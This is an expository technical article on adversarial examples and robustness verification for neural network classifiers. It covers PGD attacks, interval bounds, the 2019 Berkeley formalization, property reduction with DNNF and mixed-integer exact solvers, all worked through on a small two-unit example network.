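# Finding adversarial examples and verifying neural network robustness: how the two are related

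## Adversarial examples, robustness proofs and the question that links them

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the model gives a wrong answer. The best-known cases come from image recognition, where a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Researchers study the problem with two kinds of program: attacks, which search for an altered input that causes an error, and verifiers, which try to prove that no such input exists within stated limits. Attacks come from machine learning and computer security, while verifiers come from formal verification, which proves mathematically whether software or hardware meets its specification.

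Attacks and verifiers both work on the same network, the same original input and the same permitted changes, which raises the question of whether they solve the same problem and whether a method built for one purpose can serve the other. In principle, a network either has an adversarial example around a given input or is robust there. In practice, attacks often miss examples that exist, and verifiers often fail to prove robustness when it holds. An attack that finds nothing therefore doesn't show that the network is robust, and a verifier that fails to find a proof doesn't show that an adversarial example exists.

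Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label, and they found one that was hard to see for every network and every sample they studied. In one set of pictures, the image classifier AlexNet labeled each altered photograph an ostrich. On handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, whereas deliberate changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Random sampling therefore rarely finds adversarial examples. An attack needs a way to guide its search, and no amount of random testing can show that an input is safe.

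### Classifiers, perturbation sets and margins

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network computes this function in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. In most of the networks discussed here, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

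Whether a network is robust depends on what the attacker may do. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) expresses the attacker's power as a set of allowed perturbations. Below, "perturbation set" means the set of changed inputs that result. For images, it usually contains every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a small number ε (epsilon). This limit uses the L∞ norm, which measures distance by the largest change to any single coordinate.

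The choice of set matters. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) point out that a very small set makes a verdict of "robust" uninformative, while a very large one includes images so different from the original that a changed label would be reasonable. The set doesn't have to consist of images. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a text benchmark that represents each sentence as a point in a 30-dimensional space. The set is then a box just large enough to hold many reworded versions of one sentence.

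The margin m(x) of an input x is the score of the correct class minus the score of its strongest rival, so the network classifies x correctly when the margin is positive and incorrectly when it is negative. An adversarial example is an input in the perturbation set with a negative margin, and a network is robust at an input if the margin is positive throughout that input's perturbation set. This definition of robustness matches that of local robustness in Kwiatkowska and Zhang's (2023) survey *When to Trust AI*. The property is local because it concerns one original input at a time and does not cover the rest of the input space.

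A network small enough to solve by hand makes these definitions concrete. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two classes. The correct class always scores 1, and the rival class scores ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), so the margin is

m(x) = 1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

The original input is (0, 0), where the margin is 1. The perturbation set is the square in which each coordinate is at most ε in absolute value. The two ReLU units are those in the first layer of Kwiatkowska and Zhang's worked example.

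We can find the smallest margin on the square by considering which of the two sums are positive. If both are, the ReLU terms add up to 2·x1. If only one is, they add up to x1 + x2 or x1 − x2, and if neither is, they add up to zero. None of these can exceed 2ε inside the square, and every point on the right-hand edge reaches that value. The true minimum of the margin is therefore 1 − 2ε, and the network is robust as long as ε stays below 0.5. Checking every case is easy with two units, but the number of on-off combinations can double with each added unit, which is why exact answers require so much computation for larger networks.

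### One minimum, two bounds

An attack tries to establish the statement "there is an x in the perturbation set with m(x) < 0." A verifier tries to establish "for every x in the perturbation set, m(x) > 0." Leaving aside exact ties, where the margin is zero, each statement is the negation of the other. Both come down to the sign of a single number, the minimum of the margin over the set:

m* = min m(x), taken over all x in the perturbation set.

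Researchers with different aims have arrived at much the same optimization problem. Mądry and colleagues, who wanted to train networks that withstand attacks, describe an attack as a search for the allowed input with the highest loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, wanted proofs, and they describe verification as a search for the counterexample that violates the specification most. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, writes the verifier's task as a minimum of score differences over the perturbation set. VNN-COMP, the yearly contest among verifiers, links attack and verification in its file format. Each task file describes a counterexample, and a tool must either produce an input that fits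 the description or show that none exists.

Few methods compute m* exactly. Most approach it from one side. Suppose an attack ends its search at some input x′ in the set. The margin there cannot be lower than the minimum, so m(x′) is an upper bound on m*. A verifier usually computes a number L that it can guarantee to be no higher than the minimum, which is a lower bound. Together they give

L ≤ m* ≤ m(x′).

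If L is positive, the input is robust. If m(x′) is negative, x′ is an adversarial example, so the input is not robust. If L is zero or negative while m(x′) is zero or positive, the bounds don't determine the sign of m*, and we don't know whether the input is robust. A weak attack gives an upper bound that is valid but too far above m* to settle the question, and a weak verifier gives a lower bound that is valid but too far below it.

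All this assumes that the model is a fixed function and that robustness depends on the worst point in the set. If the model picks its answer partly at random, or if the definition of robustness tolerates a few failures, we need to restate what the attack and the verifier are each meant to bound.

### How an attack lowers the upper bound

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input alters the network's output fastest. In the version of Mądry and colleagues each step has the form

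x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t))) ].

Here L is the loss instead of a lower bound, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the input, and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of change in each coordinate. The projection Π moves any point that has left the perturbation set back to the nearest point inside it. With two classes, raising the usual loss is the same as lowering the margin.

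On the small network with ε = 0.6, the attack starts from (0.1, 0.05) with a step size of 0.2. Both sums are positive there, so the margin equals 1 − 2·x1. The attack moves x1 to 0.3 and then to 0.5, where the margin is zero. The next step would take x1 to 0.7, outside the square, so projection brings it back to 0.6. The margin is now −0.2, so the attack has found an adversarial example. The point (0.6, 0) is another, with the same margin.

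If the attack starts at (−0.3, 0.1) instead, both sums are negative, so both ReLU units output zero and the margin is flat. The gradient is zero, so the attack never moves and ends with a margin of 1, although adversarial examples exist elsewhere in the square. People run PGD from several random starting points to reduce this risk. The flat region covers a quarter of the square, so the chance that ten random starts all land in it is about one in a million.

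Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on real networks from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better, but noted that isolated points with a far higher loss could still exist. Gowal and colleagues show such a case. They ran PGD for 200 steps with ten restarts on an image of a handwritten eight, and the network still classified the worst input the attack found as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same perturbation set then found an input that the network classified as a two. The clustering is good evidence that PGD is a strong attack, but a failed PGD search does not prove that no adversarial example exists.

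### How a verifier raises the lower bound

The cheapest way to get a lower bound is to follow ranges of numbers through the network in place of single numbers. Gowal and colleagues call this interval bound propagation. It begins with the range of each input coordinate, from its original value minus ε to its original value plus ε, and records each range as a midpoint μ and a radius r. A layer with weight matrix W and constants b turns these into

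new midpoint = Wμ + b, new radius = |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix with all its entries made positive. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends of a range gives the range of its output. The procedure repeats this layer by layer up to the scores and then takes the worst combination, with the correct class at its lowest and the rival at its highest. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

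For the small network at ε = 0.4, each input has midpoint 0 and radius 0.4, so each of the two sums has midpoint 0 and radius 0.8. Each sum therefore lies between −0.8 and 0.8 before the ReLU and between 0 and 0.8 after it. The lowest margin these ranges allow is 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6. For general ε, the same steps give a lowest margin of 1 − 4ε.

The true minimum at ε = 0.4 is 0.2, so the network is robust, but the interval bound fails to show it. The gap arises because the procedure treats the two units as independent. For both to output 0.8 at once, the input would have to be (0.8, 0), which lies outside the square. Interval bounds are an example of a relaxation, a simpler problem that includes every behavior of the network and some that the network cannot produce. The relaxation's minimum is always a valid lower bound, but the impossible behaviors make it loose. A negative bound therefore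 does not mean that an adversarial example exists. Tighter relaxations and splitting the problem into smaller parts can close the gap, but they require more computation.

| ε | Interval lower bound | True minimum | Lowest margin PGD can reach | What the two bounds establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | robust |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | nothing |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | adversarial example exists |

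### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never declares a non-robust input robust. Interval bounds are sound because their ranges include every value the network can produce. However, *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that soundness in exact arithmetic does not guarantee soundness for a deployed network, which computes with rounded numbers. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound.

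A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. Interval bounds are not complete, as the small network at ε = 0.4 shows. A complete verifier must determine the sign of m* in every case, and the worst-case running time of known methods grows exponentially with network size. Meng and colleagues describe a practical trade-off among soundness, completeness and reasonable running time, in which designers usually give up one to keep the other two. Recent tools for large networks mostly lack completeness.

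A complete verifier can also serve as an attack, because if it finishes on a non-robust input, it must produce an adversarial example. For example, in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, returned 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The contest awards 10 points for a correct answer of either kind, subtracts 150 for a wrong one, and gives nothing for a timeout or an "unknown."

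Still, a counterexample is easier for an outsider to check than a claim of robustness. Anyone can test a counterexample by running the network on it once, but accepting a claim of robustness requires trusting the verifier's code or examining a proof that may be very long. Ladner and colleagues deal with this in the scoring rules. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must supply an input that breaks the specification. Requiring checkable proofs of robustness as well is a longer-term goal for the organizers.

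### Attacked and certified accuracy

Papers usually report robustness over a whole test set. True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and on which it is robust. Because m* is seldom known for every input, researchers instead report attacked accuracy, certified accuracy or both. Attacked accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which no attempted attack found an adversarial example. It is an upper bound on true robust accuracy because a better attack might succeed on some of these inputs. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and on which a verifier has proved it robust. It is a lower bound, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains for incomplete verifiers, because some robust inputs go unproved.

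Many well-known results give only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports on the models of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests each entry with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The most robust model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack with ε = 8/255 (eight steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale). Its true robust accuracy is therefore at most 75.28% and could be lower.

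The table gives both the floor and the ceiling for CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius of 2/255, and shows how far apart they can be.

| Network | Certified accuracy (lower end) | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| De Palma, trained for provable robustness, mean of six runs | 64.43% | 70.62% |
| De Palma, trained only against PGD | 1.2% | 73.26% |
| Ladner and colleagues, seven-layer network | 66.04% | 72.62% |
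| Ladner and colleagues, wider version of the same network | 60.28% | 74.61% |

For De Palma's networks, the upper end is accuracy under AutoAttack. The network trained only against PGD withstands attacks slightly better than those trained for provable robustness, yet the verifier proved it robust on only 1.2% of images within its limit of 600 seconds per image. These two results don't show whether the network is robust on most of the inputs that survived AutoAttack or on few of them, so the 1.2% does not measure how fragile it is. The certified figure also comes from only the first 500 test images, while the attacked accuracy covers the full test set. On another dataset in the same comparison, this mismatch puts certified accuracy (32.6%) above attacked accuracy (32.30%), which would be impossible on identical images. Sampling differences of that size are far too small to explain the 72-point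 gap for the PGD-trained network.

The seven-layer networks of Ladner and colleagues come from a benchmark built to be hard for verifiers. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of the 10,000 test images, and it ran out of time on 6.58% of them for the standard network and 14.33% for the wider one. Adding these undecided images to the certified ones gives the upper ends of the ranges in the table. The standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but the two ranges overlap, so the wider network is the more robust of the two if enough of its undecided images are robust.

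## The Berkeley formalization of 2019: one definition for attacks and verification

Attacks and verifiers bound the same minimum from opposite sides, so a single definition might cover both. Tommaso Dreossi, Shromona Ghosh, Alberto Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Sanjit Seshia of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed one in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They approached adversarial examples from formal verification. Earlier papers had sorted attacks into categories, but no single formulation of robustness covered most of them.

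A verification problem normally has three parts: a system S, the environment E it runs in, and a specification φ (phi) of correct behavior. The question, written S ∥ E ⊨ φ, is whether the system satisfies the specification while running in that environment. Dreossi and colleagues treat the neural network as the system, the attacker as the environment, and robustness as the specification.

### Three constraints and two optimization problems

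Their Definition 1 starts from an original input x and asks for another input x* that meets three constraints.

- Admissibility: x* belongs to a set of allowed inputs, such as images whose pixel values lie in the valid range.
- Distance: D(μ(x, x*), α) holds. Usually this means that x* lies within distance α of x, though μ can also be a measure of risk or of statistical divergence.
- Target behavior: A(x, x*, β) holds, meaning that moving from x to x* changes the network's behavior by at least β.

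If some x* meets the admissibility, distance and target behavior conditions, the network has failed at x. Admissibility and distance together describe the perturbation set from the previous section, and target behavior describes what counts as an error.

With α and β fixed, Definition 1 is a yes-or-no problem. Definition 2 turns it into an optimization problem, where an attacker either minimizes α to find the closest input that changes the network's answer or maximizes β to find the most damaging input within a fixed distance.

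The small network of the previous section, with margin 1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) and original input (0, 0), illustrates the difference. The closest point to the origin where the margin reaches zero is (0.5, 0), so the answer to the smallest-perturbation problem is 0.5, and every adversarial example lies farther out. For the largest-loss problem, with α = 0.6 and β equal to the negated margin, the answer is 0.2. We know from the first answer every radius at which the network is robust, but from the second only that it errs at radius 0.6, and by how much.

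### Four methods in the same form

Dreossi and colleagues rewrote 19 published methods in these terms. The table shows four of them. In it, t is a wrong label chosen by the attacker, y is the correct label, and f(x) is the label the network gives to x.

| Method | Distance constraint | Target behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | length of x* − x is at most α | f(x*) = t |
| Mądry and colleagues | no coordinate changes by more than α = ε | loss at (x*, y) is at least β |
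| Reluplex | x* lies in an input region around x | f(x*) lies outside the permitted outputs |
| Substitute model | length of x* − x is at most α | x* fools the substitute, and whatever fools the substitute fools the original |

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r that gives x + r the label t. In the Berkeley formalization, the limits on pixel values are the admissibility constraint, the length of r is the distance constraint, and the label t is the target behavior. Their problem is the form of Definition 2 that minimizes α.

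Mądry and colleagues run their search for the highest loss inside a training loop, which adjusts the network's weights to reduce that loss. Only the search fits Definition 1, in the form that maximizes β. The choice of β matters because a high loss does not always mean an error. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. With ten classes, a loss above about 2.3 guarantees an error, because the correct class then has a probability below one in ten and some other class must have a higher one, but a loss of 1 can occur with or without an error.

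Reluplex, a verifier that Katz and colleagues published in 2017, takes an input region and a set of permitted outputs. The table lists its task as finding an input in the region whose output is not permitted. The table therefore presents a verifier, like an attack, as a program that looks for violations.

The substitute-model attack, which Papernot and colleagues published in 2017, is for an attacker who can't see the network's weights. The attacker sends inputs to the network, trains a second network to predict the outputs, finds an adversarial example for this substitute, and tries it on the original.

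The full table also includes a row that replaces the single worst input with an average over random transformations, such as rotations. Another row is for the testing tool DeepXplore, which searches for an input on which several models disagree, although they agreed about x. A third describes a search over scenes, such as the positions of objects on a road, which a renderer turns into images. That search succeeds only if the larger system containing the network violates its own specification. The definition covers all of these because D and A can be almost any conditions. Because it is so flexible, showing that a method fits it reveals little about the method.

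### Finding a violation and proving that none exists

Dreossi and colleagues call verification an "orthogonal" problem to finding adversarial examples. To express it in their framework, they change the target behavior to ∀x*(f(x*) = f(x)), which means every x* has the same label as x. Taken literally, this reverses the verdict, even if we restrict the for-all to the perturbation set.

For the small network at ε = 0.4, every point in the square keeps its label, so the for-all statement is true. The point (0, 0) then meets all three constraints, and by Definition 1 the network has failed, although it is robust. At ε = 0.6, the point (0.6, 0) is an adversarial example, which makes the for-all statement false. No point can then meet all three constraints, so by Definition 1 the network has not failed, despite the adversarial example.

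The table avoids this problem because its verification row describes a violation. Robustness then means that no x* meets the three constraints. The "for all" belongs outside the definition, in the statement that every allowed x* fails to meet them. On this reading, "orthogonal" is the wrong word, because an attack tries to show that some allowed x* meets the constraints and a verifier tries to show that none does.

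A more serious gap is that Definition 1 does not distinguish between proving that no x* meets the constraints and failing to find one. A program that returns a valid x* settles the question, but one that returns nothing may have done either, since it can also run out of time or stop in a flat region, as PGD can. Without this distinction, the definition has no terms for soundness or completeness.

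As a result, the table puts methods with opposite guarantees in the same row and gives them identical entries. One row contains both DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly replaces the classifier with a linear approximation, and a 2018 method by Weng and colleagues that computes a certified lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If DeepFool finds an adversarial example at distance 0.7 and the other method certifies that there is none within 0.3, then 0.7 is an upper bound on that distance and 0.3 is a lower bound.

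The three constraints also leave out the attacker's knowledge. Dreossi and colleagues discuss it at length, separating white-box attackers, who can see the network's weights and gradients, from black-box attackers, who see only its outputs. But an x* that meets the constraints is adversarial however the attacker found it. Only the substitute-model row accounts for what the attacker can't see, through the condition that any input that fools the substitute also fools the original.

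That condition is an assumption about how similar the two networks are. An attacker who works on the substitute searches only for inputs that fool the substitute and hopes that they also fool the original network. Writing this hope as a constraint assumes that the attack works. The attacker can test whether x* transfers by sending it to the original network. If the label changes, x* is an ordinary adversarial example for that network, and describing it doesn't require the substitute. If the search on the substitute finds nothing, the original network may still have adversarial examples.

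### A common specification instead of a common algorithm

Most of these objections have a good reply. Dreossi and colleagues set out to separate the parts of an attacker's goal, make techniques easier to compare, and connect formal methods with the optimization methods of machine learning. A specification can do all this without describing how to search or what can be concluded when a particular program fails.

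Verification researchers have since adopted a specification of this kind. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the language of VNN-COMP's task files. A query declares one or more networks and lists conditions on their inputs and outputs. If no input meets all the conditions, the correct verdict is "unsatisfiable." For a robustness task, the conditions require the input to be in the perturbation set and some rival class to score at least as high as the correct one.

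This is close to Definition 1, but it usefully gives a negative answer an exact meaning and requires the query to state which kind of numbers the network uses. If the query specifies 32-bit floating-point numbers, the verdict has to hold for arithmetic with rounding. If it specifies real numbers, the solver may ignore rounding, and whoever writes the query accepts that the verdict could be wrong for the network as it runs in practice. The language has spread quickly. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 contest had a version in it.

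Still, even in a shared language, whether "unsatisfiable" is a proof depends on how the tool reached that answer. SobolBox, one of the 2026 entrants, evaluates a network at many well-spread points, refines the most promising ones, and reports "unsatisfiable" if the range of outputs it has observed excludes a violation. The true range can be wider, so its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. The contest results list 204 of them beside the 1,982 proofs from α,β-CROWN. Only two of SobolBox's results counted as incorrect or lacked a counterexample, so its guesses were mostly good.

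### Competing definitions of robustness

Sharing a form also leaves open which behavior to forbid. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compare four definitions that different training methods imply. Each makes a demand on every input within distance ε of the original:

- Classification robustness: the correct class keeps the highest score.
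- Strong classification robustness: the probability of the correct class stays above a threshold η, such as 0.52.
- Standard robustness: the network's output moves by at most δ.
- Lipschitz robustness: the output moves by at most a constant K times the distance that the input has moved.

All four robustness definitions fit Definition 1 if the target behavior is a violation of the requirement. Lipschitz robustness with constant K implies standard robustness with δ = Kε, and strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if η is above 0.5. There are no such implications between the two definitions that concern the class and the two that concern the size of the output change.

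Casadio and colleagues illustrate the difference between classification robustness and standard robustness with a handwritten seven that a network recognizes with only 51% confidence. If a small perturbation raises the confidence to 91%, the label stays the same, so classification robustness holds, but the output has changed a lot and standard robustness may fail. If the confidence instead drops to 49% and the label becomes nine, classification robustness fails although the output has hardly changed. They prefer definitions that limit how much the output changes, partly because the label of an image near the boundary between two classes may reasonably change.

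They then trained small networks, each with one hidden layer of 30 ReLU units, and checked them with the verifier Marabou on 200 test images at ε = 0.1. The table gives the share of clothing images from the Fashion-MNIST dataset for which each property held.

| Network trained with | Classification | Standard | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Strong classification constraint | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
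| Standard constraint | 2.0% | 65.8% | 0% |
| Lipschitz constraint | 34.0% | 100.0% | 0% |

The network in the last row is robust on all of the images, a third of them or none, depending on the definition of robustness. Some of this difference comes from the constants. Casadio and colleagues set K = 10 and δ = 10, so at ε = 0.1 the Lipschitz property allows the output to change by at most 1, while the standard property allows a change of up to 10. A claim that a network is "100% robust" therefore means little without the definition and its constants.

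The same work separates the property from the method used to test it. For any of the definitions, we can measure the number of images for which the property holds at every point in the perturbation set, the number for which PGD finds no violation, and how often a random point in the set satisfies the property. Random sampling gave 100% for standard robustness and more than 98% for strong classification robustness, figures that Casadio and colleagues consider deceptively high. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) takes a related approach to training. It combines adversarial training with differentiable logics, which turn a logical requirement into a term of the loss, and treats well-known robustness properties as special cases.

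In *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021) take as a founding principle that robustness must depend only on the classifier and the classification problem, so an attack's success rate can only estimate robustness, not define it. They begin with the probability that a random perturbation leaves the label unchanged. Requiring this probability to be 1 gives the familiar condition that every perturbation leaves the label unchanged, provided the classifier is well behaved, for example because it picks the highest of several continuous scores.

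Tibo and colleagues also separate robustness from accuracy, so a classifier that gives every input the same label counts as perfectly robust. The same is true under the rows of the Berkeley table that require f(x*) ≠ f(x), because they compare the network's output on x* with its output on x, not with the correct label. The margin used here is defined relative to the correct class, so a misclassified input is never robust. The two conventions agree on inputs that the network classifies correctly.

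### Rewriting other properties as robustness problems

A common specification becomes more useful if a program can translate one kind of problem into another. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021) built such a program, DNNF, and described it in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary attacks look for changed labels, but many safety requirements don't involve labels. DNNF rewrites such a requirement as one or more robustness problems, so that existing attacks can search for violations.

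The main example is DroNet, a network that steers a small drone. From a grayscale image of 200 by 200 pixels, it predicts a steering angle S and a probability P of collision. The requirement is that S must lie between −5 and 5 degrees whenever P is at most 0.1. DNNF first negates this requirement, so a violation is an image with P ≤ 0.1 and either S < −5 or S > 5. It then treats these two alternatives as separate problems.

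For each problem, DNNF adds layers before and after the original network. The layer in front stretches or shifts a cube with sides from 0 to 1 so that it covers the allowed inputs. DroNet's pixel values already run from 0 to 1, so here it changes nothing. The layers behind measure how far the outputs are from a violation. For a sharp turn in the positive direction, they compute

v = ReLU(P − 0.1) + ReLU(5 − S),

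where a tiny correction to the 5 takes care of the strict inequality S > 5. If P is 0.05 and S is 3, v equals 2. If P stays at 0.05 and S rises to 7, v is zero and the requirement is broken. If P is 0.3 and S is 7, v equals 0.2: the turn is sharp, but the requirement doesn't apply at that collision probability.

The new network has two classes, one with score v and the other with a score of always zero. An attack tries to make the second class win by lowering v, which serves as the margin. Unlike an ordinary margin, v can't become negative, so a tie counts as a violation. Shriver and colleagues prove that the original requirement holds exactly when all the rewritten problems are robust. The proof assumes that every number has a next smaller one, which is true in computer arithmetic but not for the real numbers. The translation can still affect how easy the search is. In this example, v adds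 a probability to an angle in degrees, so a gradient attack may respond far more strongly to one than to the other.

The method works only for properties that linear inequalities can express, but these are common. Of 17 sets of verification problems from earlier work, the algorithm handles 16 in full and the tool handles 13. The algorithm's one exception is a requirement on how a cruise-control system behaves over time.

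Shriver and colleagues then compared five attacks and a random-testing tool with the verifiers of the time, allowing an hour per problem. The table shows the violations found on three sets of problems.

| Networks | Problems | Found by verifiers | Found by attacks and random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE, steering for self-driving cars | 100 | 33 | 82 |
| Handwritten digits | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| DroNet | 10 | 0 | 10 |

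The 82 violations on DAVE include all 33 that the verifiers found. Network size explains much of the difference. One verifier found violations on a DAVE network with 10,277 neurons, but none did on a version with 82,669. The median time for a successful attack rose only from 20.2 to 20.7 seconds between the two. The verifiers couldn't run on DroNet because they didn't support its structure.

These counts favor attacks because they include only violations. One of the verifiers, ERAN, is mainly for proving properties and couldn't have found any violations. For the 18 DAVE problems on which every attack failed, the attacks don't show whether the requirement holds. Shriver and colleagues therefore recommend running both attacks and verifiers.

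The verifiers in that comparison are now old, and current ones often include attacks. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant in the 2026 contest, runs PGD first and then tries to prove the property with bound propagation. It found 1,007 valid counterexamples with PGD alone, while α,β-CROWN, which took part in more benchmarks, found 1,182. Attacks thus still find many of the violations, but they now run inside the verifier.

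Shriver's newer tool, Agate, entered the same contest. DNNF creates a separate network for each way of breaking a requirement, whereas Agate combines them all into a single model. In principle, taking the smallest of the values v is enough, since it reaches zero as soon as any one of them does. Agate then runs an attack on the model alongside a verifier that uses interval bounds and splits the input region into smaller parts. Both methods work on the same quantity. The attack tries to bring it down to zero, and the verifier tries to prove that it stays above zero.

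Agate finished last of 13 tools in the regular track, with a score of zero. The judges credited it with 254 proofs and no counterexamples, and recorded 955 results as incorrect or missing a counterexample. Shriver attributes the invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that prepared them for submission, and has since fixed it. The result is therefore poor evidence of whether the single-model design works. But it shows a practical risk of translating problems, because a solution to the rewritten problem counts only if the program can turn it back into a valid input for the original network.

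Such rewriting also has a theoretical limit. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, sorts properties by the quantifiers ("there exists" and "for all") in their definitions. If a property makes one for-all statement about the inputs of a fixed ReLU network, adding a few nodes turns it into an ordinary verification problem. Wurm shows that checking monotonicity, for instance whether a credit-risk score never falls when a risk factor rises, belongs to the same complexity class as certifying robustness. In both cases, a single counterexample refutes the property.

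A backdoor is a hidden weakness that makes a network give a chosen label to any image carrying a particular patch of pixels. Detecting one means asking whether there is a patch such that, for all images carrying it, the network gives that label. Here a for-all does belong inside the target behavior, because whether it holds depends on the patch. Wurm proves that with a finite set of pixel values, this problem is one level above certifying robustness in the polynomial hierarchy, a standard ranking of computational problems by difficulty. Unless that hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely, no method can reduce backdoor detection to a number of robustness checks that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

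## Exact solvers: finding the nearest adversarial example and proving that none is closer

Most attacks and verifiers bound the minimum margin from only one side. An exact solver tightens both the upper and lower bounds until they meet. It can also solve the smallest-perturbation form of the Berkeley problem, finding the closest input on which the network errs and proving in the same computation that no closer one exists.

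### Encoding a ReLU with a 0-1 variable

A ReLU network is linear apart from its ReLUs. A linear program minimizes a linear function subject to linear inequalities, and solvers handle even large ones quickly. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, and it can describe a ReLU exactly.

The encoding in Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, starts with a range l ≤ z ≤ u for the input z of each ReLU. Interval bounds can supply this range. If u is at most zero, the unit always outputs zero, and if l is at least zero, it always outputs z. Such a unit is "stable" and needs no special treatment. An unstable unit, whose input could have either sign, gets a variable a that must be 0 or 1. Four inequalities then tie the output y to the input:

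y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be zero, and the fourth holds automatically because z is never below l. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the third holds automatically because z is never above u. The variable a therefore indicates whether the unit is on. Once the solver has fixed every such variable, the remaining problem is a linear program.

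To find the nearest adversarial example in the L∞ norm, we add a variable d, require that no coordinate of the new input differ from the original by more than d, and minimize d subject to a margin of at most zero. The constraint has to allow ties, because for any input with a strictly negative margin, there is another such input closer to the original. Similar encodings exist for ensembles of decision trees.

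### Solving the small network

The small network has the margin 1 − y1 − y2, where y1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and y2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). PGD has already found an adversarial example at (0.6, 0), so the nearest one is at most 0.6 away from the origin. Within that distance, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each lie between −1.2 and 1.2, so both units are unstable.

A solver begins by letting the 0-1 variables take any value between 0 and 1. In this relaxation, y can be as large as u(z − l)/(u − l), which is 0.6 + z/2 with these bounds. The solver then fixes the variables one at a time and solves a linear program for each case.

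| Variables fixed so far | Smallest distance the linear program allows |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| a1 = 0 | 0.4 |
| a1 = 1 | 0.2 |
| a1 = 0, a2 = 0 | no solution |
| a1 = 0, a2 = 1 | 0.5 |
| a1 = 1, a2 = 0 | 0.5 |
| a1 = 1, a2 = 1 | 0.5 |

With no variables fixed, the relaxation allows both units to output 0.6 at the origin, where they actually output zero, so the bound is useless. Fixing a1 raises the bound to 0.2, the lower of the values from the two cases. Fixing both variables removes the relaxation. With both units on, the margin is 1 − 2·x1, so an adversarial example needs x1 to be at least 0.5, and the point (0.5, 0) achieves this. The two cases with one unit on give the same distance, at the corners (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5).

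The smallest distance is therefore 0.5, because the point (0.5, 0) is an adversarial example at that distance and the linear programs rule out any closer one. This procedure, called branch and bound, splits a problem, bounds each part and discards the parts that can't contain a better answer. If it stops early, it still gives bounds on the distance. After the split on a1, for example, we would know that the nearest example is between 0.2 and 0.6 away.

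### Reluplex and the search for a feasible point

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) instead extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex repeatedly adjusts variables that are outside their bounds until all of them are within bounds or it can show that this is impossible. Reluplex gives each ReLU an input variable and an output variable, and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It repairs a mismatch by changing one of the two variables, then continues. It splits the problem into cases where a ReLU is "on" or "off" only after repairing that ReLU five times.

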